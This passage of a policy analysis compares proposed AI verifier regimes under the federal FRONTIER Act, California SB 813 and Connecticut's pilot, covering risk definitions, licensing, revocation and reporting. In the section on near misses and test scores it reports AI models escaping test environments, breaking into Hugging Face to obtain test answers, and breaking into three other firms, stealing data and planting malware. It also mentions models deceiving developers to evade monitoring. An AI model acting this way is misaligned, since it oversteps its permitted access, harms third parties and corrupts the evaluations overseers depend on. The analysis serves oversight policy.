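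In this text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways. It might give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Lawful federal activity doesn't count.

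The federal bill's definition is limited to a "single incident", so it doesn't cover the self-harm example. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would fall outside the definition, however clear the evidence.

The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this the benchmark for IVO assessment. On the simplest reading, a verifier would multiply the probability of each disaster by the harm it would cause, add up the results and compare the total with the expected benefits.

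This definition could permit a lot of risk. For example, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion a year and a 5% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $50 billion a year. Even if a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster to 1%, the definition wouldn't require the developer to install it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a particular precaution was worth its cost, and by that test leaving out the safeguard would be indefensible.

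The FRONTIER Act's definition compares all of a model's benefits with all of its catastrophic risks, which makes it hard for a very useful model to fail. US chemicals law offers an older version of the same idea that avoids this problem. Legal Planet's *The Unreasonable Risk of TSCA Reform* (2015) quotes the legislative history of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which explained "unreasonable risk" as a balance between the probability and severity of harm and the benefits society would lose because of a proposed regulation. Regulators also had to consider whether substitutes were available. They were therefore weighing the gains from a restriction against the losses it would cause.

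There are decent reasons to count benefits somewhere, since a fixed ceiling on risk can keep out a technology that would have saved lives. Legal Planet points out that most people accept more risk from a substance that serves an important purpose. Paul Libus, an associate at the law firm Van Ness Feldman, criticizes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for trying to eliminate even the most remote risks of advanced reactors while ignoring the reactors' benefits. But a legislature could count benefits and still require every safeguard that is worth its cost.

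The July text also leaves open whose forecast of the benefits to use. The developer has the best information about the benefits but also a strong incentive to overestimate them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the bill leaves AI companies to do their own cost-benefit analysis of whether to release a high-risk model. That is partly unfair, because the IVO must give its own opinion and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. But the developer decides whether to release the model, and under the July text the Secretary of Commerce can suspend it only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wanted the government to have tools to act earlier. Trahan's later revision would let a regulator block dangerous models.

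Beyond the definition, the bill leaves the details to the verifier, at least at first. A license applicant must submit a plan with proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every element adequate. The bill sets no numerical target. Developers would set risk thresholds in their own frameworks, as most already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry survey, found that these thresholds vary between companies. A verifier would have to determine whether these different thresholds all satisfy the same comparison of benefits and risks.

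Connecticut's pilot leaves even the definition of acceptable risk to the applicant. Under section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), each applicant names the risks it wants to cover. For each risk, it proposes a definition of the acceptable level, metrics, target levels with the data behind them, and a protocol for checking that certified models keep meeting the targets. Verifiers assess whether models follow best practices for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy harms and "other harms". This scope is wider than the official summary suggests, which describes a check on compliance with state AI and privacy laws.

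| Step | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Congress defines catastrophic risk | The act lists broad kinds of harm; the applicant picks specific risks |
| Acceptable level | Congress: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The applicant proposes a definition |
| Metric | The applicant proposes it; the Under Secretary must find it adequate | The applicant proposes it |
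| Target level | No number; it depends on the estimated benefits | The applicant proposes it and gives its data sources |
| Test | The applicant proposes it, within federal minimum requirements | The applicant proposes it, within minimum standards agreed with the state |
| Pass mark | The verifier's professional judgment | Follows from the applicant's targets and protocol |

In Connecticut's pilot, applicants propose risks and targets and the state chooses among the proposals, so Fathom overstates the state's role when it describes the pilot as one "in which the state sets safety outcomes". The Department of Consumer Protection does have the final say, since it can turn an applicant down and must sign an agreement with each verifier that defines which harms the program covers. But a regulator that chooses among proposals has less control than one that decides what it wants and then looks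 for someone to check it, especially if it has few AI experts of its own. An applicant has good reason to propose risks that its existing tools can measure and targets that its future clients can meet.

An applicant's metrics must be able to show whether its own definition of acceptable risk produces beneficial outcomes, an unusual requirement that may help. If the department enforces it seriously, a verifier will have to show that models meeting its target do less harm in practice, which is more than most testing organizations attempt now.

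The approach is defensible for a pilot, because five verifiers with five definitions could teach the state something that a single definition, written in advance by officials, would not. But it would be a mistake for officials to treat the results as proof that the public is safe. The University of Connecticut's institute may judge the program partly by whether it reached target levels that the verifiers themselves proposed, so easy targets could make the program look successful.

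### Disasters that have not happened yet

Verifying self-harm outcomes works, to the extent it does, because failures happen often enough to count. The FRONTIER Act deals with events that everyone hopes will never happen, and it would apply to only a handful of companies, so even the most diligent verifier would have too few failures to draw statistical conclusions from.

If a developer has a fixed chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly take the highest plausible *p* after such a record to be the value that would make the record only 5% likely. This value, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

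Five developers that operate for four years provide 20 developer-years of experience. If none of them causes a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk is 3/20, or about 15% a year for each developer (14% by the exact formula). The true risk may be far lower, but the clean record can't rule out 15%, and nobody would call a 15% yearly risk of mass death safe. Lowering the upper bound to 1% a year would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for the five developers.

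The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge verifiers. Suppose a careful verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a careless verifier's clients each have a 5% chance. After ten developer-years each, the careful verifier has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has about a 60% chance. If an official initially thinks a verifier is equally likely to be careful or careless, a clean record raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 60%.

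Outcomes alone can't distinguish a good verifier from a lucky one soon enough to be useful. A catastrophe would be more informative, raising the probability that the official was looking at the careless verifier to about 80%. But people would already have died, and there would still be about a 20% chance that the official was blaming the careful verifier for bad luck.

These calculations are also too optimistic because they treat every year as the same. Developers keep releasing more capable models, so a safe year with an older model is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. The companies' risks may also be related. If all the developers rely on the same flawed safeguard, 20 developer-years provide much less information than 20 independent ones would.

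Freedman hopes verifiers will answer for real-world outcomes, which is realistic for frequent harms such as car crashes. A law that threatens to remove a verifier after its clients cause a catastrophe may also make the verifier more careful, but officials can't use the absence of catastrophes to decide who deserves a license.

### Near misses and test scores

Supporters of the model can reply that officials don't have to wait for a disaster, because they can look at near misses, the rate of smaller failures, and test results, all of which provide far more data than disasters do.

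The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Catastrophic harm is one kind of incident. The other kinds don't require harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer loses control of the model, or the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

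Two disclosures in July 2026 show how valuable such reports could be. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had earlier broken into the systems of three other firms, stealing data from one and leaving malware at another. The models had used internet access that a contractor had mistakenly given to a test environment. None of these incidents came close to the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, but they are better evidence about the risk than another year without a disaster would be.

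It also shows why incident counts are an unreliable measure of safety. Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins when they happened, and a duty to report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it doesn't cover incidents that nobody notices. Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public heard of these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them. If officials ranked developers by reported incidents, a company with excellent monitoring could look worse than one that never checks its logs. The July text also doesn't define loss of control, so two companies might classify the same event differently.

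Counting near misses doesn't fully solve the statistical problem either. The expected number of catastrophes is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If a developer has ten serious near misses a year and one in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, the risk is about 1% a year. If one in 50 would, the risk is close to 20%. Officials can count near misses, but they have hardly any data on how often one would become a catastrophe. Incident rates are therefore better for spotting a developer whose safety is getting worse than for showing that any developer is safe enough.

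Test results, by contrast, can be produced in any number before a model reaches the public, and a verifier can run the same tests on every developer. But test results are a good substitute only if they predict real disasters, and many of the tests for severe risks are missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and found that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. Panelists at Fathom's February 2026 workshop said that evaluations tend to cover harms that people already know about and know how to measure.

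Once a certificate depends on a substitute measure, developers will also work to improve that measure, whether or not safety improves with it. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that a California law requiring chatbot companies to have a protocol for suicidal users will lead chatbots to answer any hint of distress by repeating the 988 number or ending the conversation. A verifier that counted harmful replies would give such a chatbot an excellent score, even though a teenager who wanted to talk would be worse off. Techdirt is arguing against more liability and offers a forecast rather than a measurement, but companies do have an incentive to respond this way, and a certificate based on that count would add to it.

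Test results show signs of a similar gap. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content, but still rated their overall risk to teenagers seeking mental health support "unacceptable" because they couldn't safely handle the full range of conditions. We would expect this pattern if developers fixed whatever testers checked most often, but it isn't proof, since explicit statements are also the easiest to detect. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

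The model itself can cheat on a test. According to Freedman and Hadfield, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. If nobody had noticed, the developer and any verifier relying on the result would have recorded an undeserved high score.

Verifiers can make tests harder to game. They can keep the questions secret and change them often, while publishing the target so that the public can debate it. They can measure the likely side effects of gaming, for example by counting how often a chatbot abandons a user who only wanted to talk. Where harm is common, they can also compare test scores with real conversations and drop tests that don't predict harm. This last check matters most, but it isn't available for catastrophes.

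A reader who commented on Fathom's companion chatbot article drew a different lesson from agency theory, the study of how to supervise someone whose work is hard to observe. The reader's lesson was that when results are hard to measure, supervisors should monitor behavior directly. For frontier models, that would mean checking whether the developer tests before release, whether anyone reads the monitoring logs, and whether managers delay a launch when staff find a problem. The FRONTIER Act already has verifiers assess governance and monitoring alongside safeguards, so its outcome standard would depend heavily on evidence about process. A verifier with good judgment can learn a lot this way, but officials can't check that judgment against a record of disasters, so they would need enough expertise to evaluate the verifier's reasoning themselves.

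## How verifiers are licensed, supervised and removed

Officials will seldom watch a verifier at work. They control verifiers mainly by choosing who gets a license, requiring license holders to report, and revoking licenses. The main designs are SB 813 as amended in March 2025, SB 813 as enacted, Connecticut's pilot program, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July bill, according to the U.S. House record. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised it and that Jay Obernolte, who co-led the July version, isn't formally on the new one.

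### The application

The March 2025 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) required an applicant to send the attorney general a ten-part plan. The applicant had to explain how it would audit developers, handle high-impact risks such as biological weapons and "malign persuasion", and protect whistleblowers at the developers it certified. It also had to specify which changes to a certified model would require a new certificate.

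The attorney general would then consider the applicant's staff, the rigor of its methods and its independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan. This kept officials from writing technical rules indirectly. It also meant that if one part of a mostly good application was poor, they could only reject the whole application and wait for a better one. Because the bill required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO, a sole applicant in the first round could almost have set its own terms.

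Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection has more room to bargain. Under the bill as the state Senate passed it in April 2026, the department must sign a memorandum of understanding with each verifier, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. The memorandum sets minimum standards for verification and procedures for suspending a client. It also requires the verifier to have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data or intended use. Officials can therefore accept a promising applicant and tighten the weak parts of its proposal. But the verifier will usually know far more than the department about which terms matter, and minimum standards could differ among five verifiers that negotiate separately.

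The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires more of the licensing official. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses are safe enough. No plan could meet that standard if it were read literally, because a verifier can find a weakness and recommend a fix, but the developer decides whether to make it. The Under Secretary would have to accept something like a plan that would catch most serious problems, and would have a lot of discretion over what that means.

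The Under Secretary's rules must provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking licenses. Specialists in biological weapons, for example, could explain why an applicant's tests would miss an important route to making one. But the bill sets no conditions on who may sit on a panel, and the best-qualified people will often work for a developer or a rival verifier.

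The federal license covers only the assessment of whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. A wider group of developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. The auditor would not need a license but would have to show competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier safety. This would let new firms build a record before they apply for a license.

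California's enacted law, which GovBuddy reproduces, leaves most of the rules for licensing, supervising and removing verifiers for later. In setting its criteria, the Government Operations Agency must at least consider whether verifiers can assess risks, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of their clients. The agency doesn't have to find that an applicant's methods work, but applicants must disclose those methods, so it could make their quality one of its criteria.

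### Independence as a condition of the license

The standard in both the March 2025 text and the July federal bill is independence from the AI industry. The standard in California's enacted law is independence from "the party being assessed", which is much easier to meet. A consulting firm that earned all its revenue from AI companies could qualify if no client controlled its conclusions. A subsidiary of one AI developer might qualify to check that developer's rivals, unless the agency treated the rivalry as a conflict of interest, as it should.

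The stricter rule is better in principle but harder to apply, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a company that builds them. The July bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide what counts as adequate independence. A sensible rule would probably let a verifier hire a former OpenAI engineer but require the engineer to sell any OpenAI shares first.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to police than those over shares. A tester who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient now, and none of the four designs sets a waiting period before verifiers' staff can work for a client. US financial auditing has had a limited waiting period since 2002. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

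Verifiers would also be largely responsible for checking their own independence. The March 2025 text required them to audit their own board, resources, funding and any civil society role in their evaluations every year, and to report the results to the attorney general. The July federal bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leadership. Disclosure is useful because outsiders can check it, but relying on self-audits is odd in a scheme that exists because companies shouldn't evaluate themselves.

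### Reports and renewal

A license under California's March 2025 text expired after three years, and the verifier had to reapply. The enacted law has no fixed term. The July federal bill's licensing provisions have no term or renewal either, so a license would last until the Under Secretary revoked it. Connecticut's approvals are limited in time because the pilot runs only from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2030.

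If licenses expire, verifiers must show at renewal that their methods are still good, and officials can decline to renew without accusing anyone of misconduct. To revoke a license, officials must show that something has gone wrong. The July bill sets no license term, but it partly makes up for this by requiring revocation if new technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete. Officials would still have to notice the problem and probably defend their decision against a firm whose business depended on the license. A renewable term of a year or two would be simpler.

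The designs also differ in how much officials would learn while a license is in force. The July federal bill would give them the most information. Verifiers would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, and within seven days if they concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could also request the full report and the material behind it.

Each verifier will send California's agency one report a year, starting at least 12 months after designation. The report summarizes the verifier's standards and methods and lists relevant changes to its governance, funding and application. It doesn't have to include how many systems the verifier audited, what it found or whether any of those systems later caused harm. The March 2025 text would have required combined results, along with whether developers had carried out the fixes their MRO prescribed.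 The enacted law allows the agency to remove a verifier for misrepresentations in its audit reports but doesn't require verifiers to send the agency those reports. The agency should ask for them when it writes its procedures.

In Connecticut, verifiers will send data and annual reports to the attorney general, while the consumer protection commissioner will decide whether to suspend them. The two offices will have to share what they learn. The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, 18 months after it starts. Some verifiers may have only a few months of results by then.

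### When a certified model fails

All four designs let officials act against a verifier that has misled them or lost its independence. The strongest sanction is revoking a verifier's license because a model it approved turned out to be unsafe. Fathom considers this sanction essential to the scheme and praised the July bill for letting government revoke a license when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

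The March 2025 text had the bluntest version, which let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified model or application caused "a significant harm", whether or not the MRO had done anything wrong. An MRO with many clients would very likely have met that condition. If it certified 200 products and each had a 1% chance of causing significant harm in a year, the chance of at least one such harm would be about 87%. Revocation was optional, so in practice most large MROs would have kept their designations at the attorney general's discretion.

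Connecticut has a more sensible test. The commissioner may suspend or revoke approval if a verified model has caused the type of harm the program was supposed to prevent, and the harm "reflects a material deficiency" in the program's methodologies, standards or verification processes. Suppose a certified chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm after 300 turns of conversation. If the verifier tested only the first 20 turns, its method was deficient. If it ran long conversations and measured a failure rate within the agreed target, one failure doesn't show that it tested badly. The commissioner could still argue that the target was too loose, because Connecticut's test also covers standards, but that would be awkward if the department had accepted the target in the memorandum.

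The test requires the commissioner to work out why the verifier missed the problem. This takes more skill than counting harms, and the verifier will hold most of the evidence. If the commissioner can't establish the reason, the department can still remove the verifier if its continued participation "would not be in the public interest".

The July federal bill is stricter in one way, because revocation is mandatory once the Under Secretary finds that models a verifier has verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation. This can happen even if nobody has been hurt. A serious near miss could be enough if it showed that the safeguards were inadequate.

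The bill makes an exception for a verifier that gave proper warning. Suppose a verifier reports in March that a developer's safeguards miss requests for help with a nerve agent, and recommends a filter that would stop them. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The developer refuses to install the filter, and in June the Under Secretary finds that the model falls short. The verifier keeps its license if it can show that it identified the failure in a report, that its recommended fix was adequate, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal rather than any deficiency in the verifier's own work.

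The exception is a good incentive because it makes reporting a serious problem the verifier's best protection, even if the verifier discovered the problem late. Otherwise, the verifier would have a reason to keep quiet. The exception also seems fair, because verifiers can't force developers to act.

But the exception is narrow. If the developer had installed the filter and it hadn't worked, the verifier would lose its license for recommending an inadequate fix. A verifier that missed a flaw nobody yet knew how to detect would also lose its license, because the exception makes no allowance for reasonable care. The science is young, so some of the best verifiers will make such mistakes. Connecticut's test would let officials distinguish a careless verifier from one that used the best methods available.

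The exception may also encourage defensive reporting. A verifier could list every weakness it can imagine and recommend an expensive fix for each, so that almost any later failure would match an earlier warning. Developers would then find it harder to tell which warnings were urgent. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings by seriousness.

Losing the license matters more under the July bill because verifiers would face few other penalties. The fines in its verification section apply only to developers. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection is reasonable, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt a small testing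 organization, but it leaves revocation as the main way to keep verifiers careful.

Under California's enacted law, the agency's procedures for removing a verifier must require it to consider failures to follow "appropriate standards", poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that calls the verifier's competence into question. The law does not make harm a ground for removal. A disaster involving a system the verifier had audited could prompt the agency to investigate on the listed grounds, but to remove the verifier, the agency would have to show that its work was poor.

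| Design | What officials consider before licensing | How long the license lasts | If an approved model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Staff, quality of the plan, independence from the industry | Three years, then a new application | Attorney general may revoke after any "significant harm" |
| SB 813, as enacted | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No fixed term | No specific ground for removal |
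| Connecticut pilot, Senate-passed text | Application, followed by a negotiated memorandum | Until the pilot ends on June 30, 2030 | Commissioner may suspend or revoke if the harm reflects a material deficiency |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independence from the industry; adequacy of every element of the plan | No fixed term | Under Secretary must revoke, unless the verifier gave adequate warning |

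### Judging the judges

Officials who know too little about AI to regulate it may also struggle to judge verifiers. Supporters can answer that reviewing work is easier than doing it. An official who couldn't design a test for dangerous biological knowledge might still notice that a verifier tested only in English or copied its conclusions from the developer's report.

A provision in the July federal bill strengthens this answer. The Under Secretary could at any time order another assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, and could have a different verifier do it. Officials could then see whether two licensed experts disagreed without knowing the right answer.

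If two verifiers each catch a serious flaw 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 32% of such flaws and both miss only 4%. If they use the same methods and always make the same mistakes, they will never disagree and will both miss 20%. Repeat assessments are therefore worth much more when verifiers work in different ways, which officials should consider when choosing whom to license.

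The best real-world test of the supporters' answer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers for a sample of audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't redo the audits.

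Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2024 figure was about 20% for the four largest firms. These rates overstate how common bad audits are, because the PCAOB deliberately picks risky ones, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, they support the claim that a regulator can find poor work by reviewing it, without waiting for a scandal like Enron.

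The evidence that review leads to better work is less encouraging. More than twenty years after the PCAOB began, its inspectors were still finding serious gaps in a large share of the audits they chose to examine. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, also tried to cheat the inspections. It hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which gave it a chance to revise the files beforehand. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle federal charges over this and over employees' cheating on training exams. An agency that supervises AI verifiers would need to keep its choice of files secret and restrict staff moves to the firms it inspects.

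The PCAOB also has advantages that an AI regulator wouldn't have. Its inspectors check audits against detailed auditing standards, and comparable standards hardly exist for AI. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, raised mainly from fees on listed companies. California's law includes no appropriation or fee to pay for supervision. Under the July federal bill, large developers would pay a fee, but it would cover only the cost of a register of developers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write both the licensing rules and the rules for developers' safety frameworks.

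Inspectors also need good records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The Act's July text would require verifiers to describe their methods in each report and keep supporting materials for five years, but its verification section has no rule about recording tests and judgments as they happen. Without such records, an inspector might see only the tidy explanation a verifier wrote afterward.

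The PCAOB's experience is therefore evidence that a well-funded agency with clear standards can catch sloppy work. It is much weaker evidence that a small state office can tell which of two serious verifiers has the better test for a danger nobody has seen.

### How many verifiers the market can support

Very few companies would need a verifier for catastrophic risk. Six of them, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors won't need a federal license that could be revoked, but the six companies give a rough idea of the size of the market for licensed verifiers.

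If three verifiers shared six clients equally, each would have two, and losing one would cost it about half its revenue. A single verifier would have a monopoly. With six verifiers, each company would have its own, and officials would have little basis for comparing verifiers unless they ordered repeat assessments.

A lack of money is unlikely to limit the number of verifiers. A developer that barely met the July federal bill's spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. One percent of that is $33 million, enough to pay 66 specialists $500,000 each, so each developer could easily fund its own verifier. The harder problem is finding enough specialists who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them.

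The July bill would let verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment, which should help new ones enter. A firm that is good at cybersecurity could hire a biosecurity laboratory instead of building one. But if all three verifiers hired the same laboratory, any mistake it made would appear in every assessment. The licensed verifier remains responsible for a subcontractor's work, so applying the revocation rule strictly could then remove all three at once.

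Its timing could make the shortage worse. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first license goes to a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement", even if that verifier could take only one client. If only one small verifier had qualified, the Under Secretary would face heavy pressure to license weaker applicants before the year ended. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin.

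The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and independence, and barriers to entry. The first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before most developers had to hire a verifier.

The shortage of verifiers also makes the threat of revocation less credible. A developer whose verifier lost its license would have to find another, and the bill's verification section gives the developer no grace period. Fines for failing to retain a verifier could reach $1 million a day. An Under Secretary who removed one of only two verifiers could put several of the country's most important technology companies in breach of the law at once. Mandatory revocation doesn't solve this, because it applies only after the Under Secretary makes a finding, and an official who fears the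 consequences can avoid making one.

It can be hard to punish or remove a verifier when there are few others, and accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing listed companies, which left four large firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That year KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. A conviction might have reduced the four firms to three. The US attorney general said that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

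Andersen's collapse also suggests that AI developers could replace a verifier that lost its license. More than 2,000 listed companies had to find new auditors, and most did so within months, partly because other firms hired Andersen's staff. A verifier's competent employees could likewise move to other firms. Only five or six AI developers would need new verifiers, which should make the move easier, though a new verifier would need time to learn how each company's models and safeguards worked.

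Lesser penalties would be easier to use than revoking a license. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking new listed audit clients for six months because of its business dealings with a company it audited. An AI regulator could similarly bar a verifier from taking new clients, or remove the person who led a bad assessment. Connecticut and California both provide for suspension as well as removal, and the July federal bill would allow rules that require corrective action. If developers had a fixed period to replace a verifier, perhaps 90 days with a second verifier watching the most serious risks, the regulator could more easily revoke a license when a lesser penalty wasn't enough.

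## What a verification involves and what it can show

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier a developer hires would assess it continuously rather than inspect it once a year. The July 2026 text in the U.S. House of Representatives, which Trahan has since revised, is the most detailed account of how this would work. The verifier would carry out an "ongoing assessment" of the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. The assessment would cover models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells.

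### Access to the developer

The developer must give the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else the assessment reasonably requires. Each kind of access can reveal something the others don't. In the earlier example, the verifier finds in March that a developer's safeguards miss requests for help with a nerve agent. The developer's records would show which chemical weapons tests it ran, and its staff could explain why they dropped one. With access to the system, the verifier could try its own requests, including on a version without safeguards, to find out how much information about nerve agents the model can provide.

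Interviews help only if employees speak freely, and the bill's verification section doesn't protect those who do. Connecticut's act, by contrast, bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Large developers must also let those employees report anonymously inside the company. Those anonymous reports go to management rather than to a verifier, but the ban on punishment might still make it less risky for employees to speak candidly in an interview.

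Under the bill, a developer could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules on its verifier if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It could restrict compliance auditors more, forbidding them to take notes or copy documents and requiring them to read everything on its premises. The difference makes sense, because an auditor can compare a policy with the records in a reading room, while a verifier judging whether safeguards work has to run experiments and reanalyze data.

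The two sides will still argue about what an assessment reasonably needs. A verifier might ask for the training data to check whether the developer removed papers on nerve agents, and the developer might answer that its test results are enough. The verifier could refer the matter to the US Attorney General, since refusing access can cost a developer up to $1 million a day, but a court case could easily outlast the assessment. The verifier must also describe any material limit on its access in its report. That rule will probably matter more in practice, because officials can learn from the report what the verifier couldn't examine.

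Access on this scale also creates a security problem. A verifier with two or three clients would hold the secrets of rival developers and would have to keep its unredacted reports and supporting materials for five years, so hackers would have good reason to attack it. The bill calls for a secure way to send reports to the government, but it doesn't explicitly require an applicant's plan to cover the verifier's own cybersecurity. The Under Secretary should add this requirement by regulation.

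### From the report to the government filing

Each report covers what the verifier examined and how, any weaknesses it found, and the fixes it recommends. A senior person at the verifier signs it to certify that it is accurate, leaves out nothing material, and comes from a qualified team without conflicts of interest. The verifier must send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't block a finding after the verifier submits it. But the verification section doesn't stop the verifier from showing the developer a draft first. Auditors often do this to catch factual errors, and it also gives the developer a chance to press for softer wording.

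The table follows the nerve agent example, assuming the verifier reports on March 1 and changes its mind in June. Each date is the latest the bill would allow.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer. It recommends a filter. |
| March 15 (14 days later) | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do. |
| March 22 (7 days after the response) | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. |
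| March 31 (30 days after the report) | The developer files a summary of the findings and the verifier's opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted report. |
| June 1 | The verifier concludes that a new version of the model can get around the filter. |
| June 4 (72 hours later) | If the risk is imminent, the verifier refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. |
| June 8 (7 days after the conclusion) | The verifier sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. |
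| June 15 | The developer responds to the verifier. |
| June 22 | The verifier gives its opinion on the response. |
| June 29 (21 days after the supplemental report) | The developer files its response and the opinion with the Under Secretary. |
| September 1 | The next regular report is due. |

The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the verification section doesn't require it to carry them out. The section's fines cover refused access, missed filings and misleading statements to the government. A developer could reply on March 15 that it plans to do nothing. The verifier would call that inadequate, and the Under Secretary would know by March 31. This gives officials good information, but whether the model becomes safer depends on the developer's willingness to act and on the government's power to halt a model.

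Fourteen days is enough time to add a filter but not to retrain a model so that it can no longer explain how to make a nerve agent. For a slower fix, the verifier would have to base its opinion on the developer's promise to make it. If the developer broke that promise, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that the developer's filing was no longer accurate. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer had made the fix.

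The deadlines for reporting bad news start only when the verifier reaches a conclusion. If a customer reports on May 1 that the filter doesn't work, the verifier could study the complaint for a month without missing a deadline. The verifier needs some time to investigate, and requiring it to report every rumor would swamp the Under Secretary. But requiring it to record when it first received the information would at least let officials spot a slow verifier.

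The 72-hour rule also needs a better definition of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a model with a steady 1% chance of causing a disaster poses a present risk, so a verifier would have to refer almost any serious failure to the Secretary. Most verifiers would probably read "imminent" in its ordinary sense, but some might take that to mean within days and others within months.

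### What the public sees

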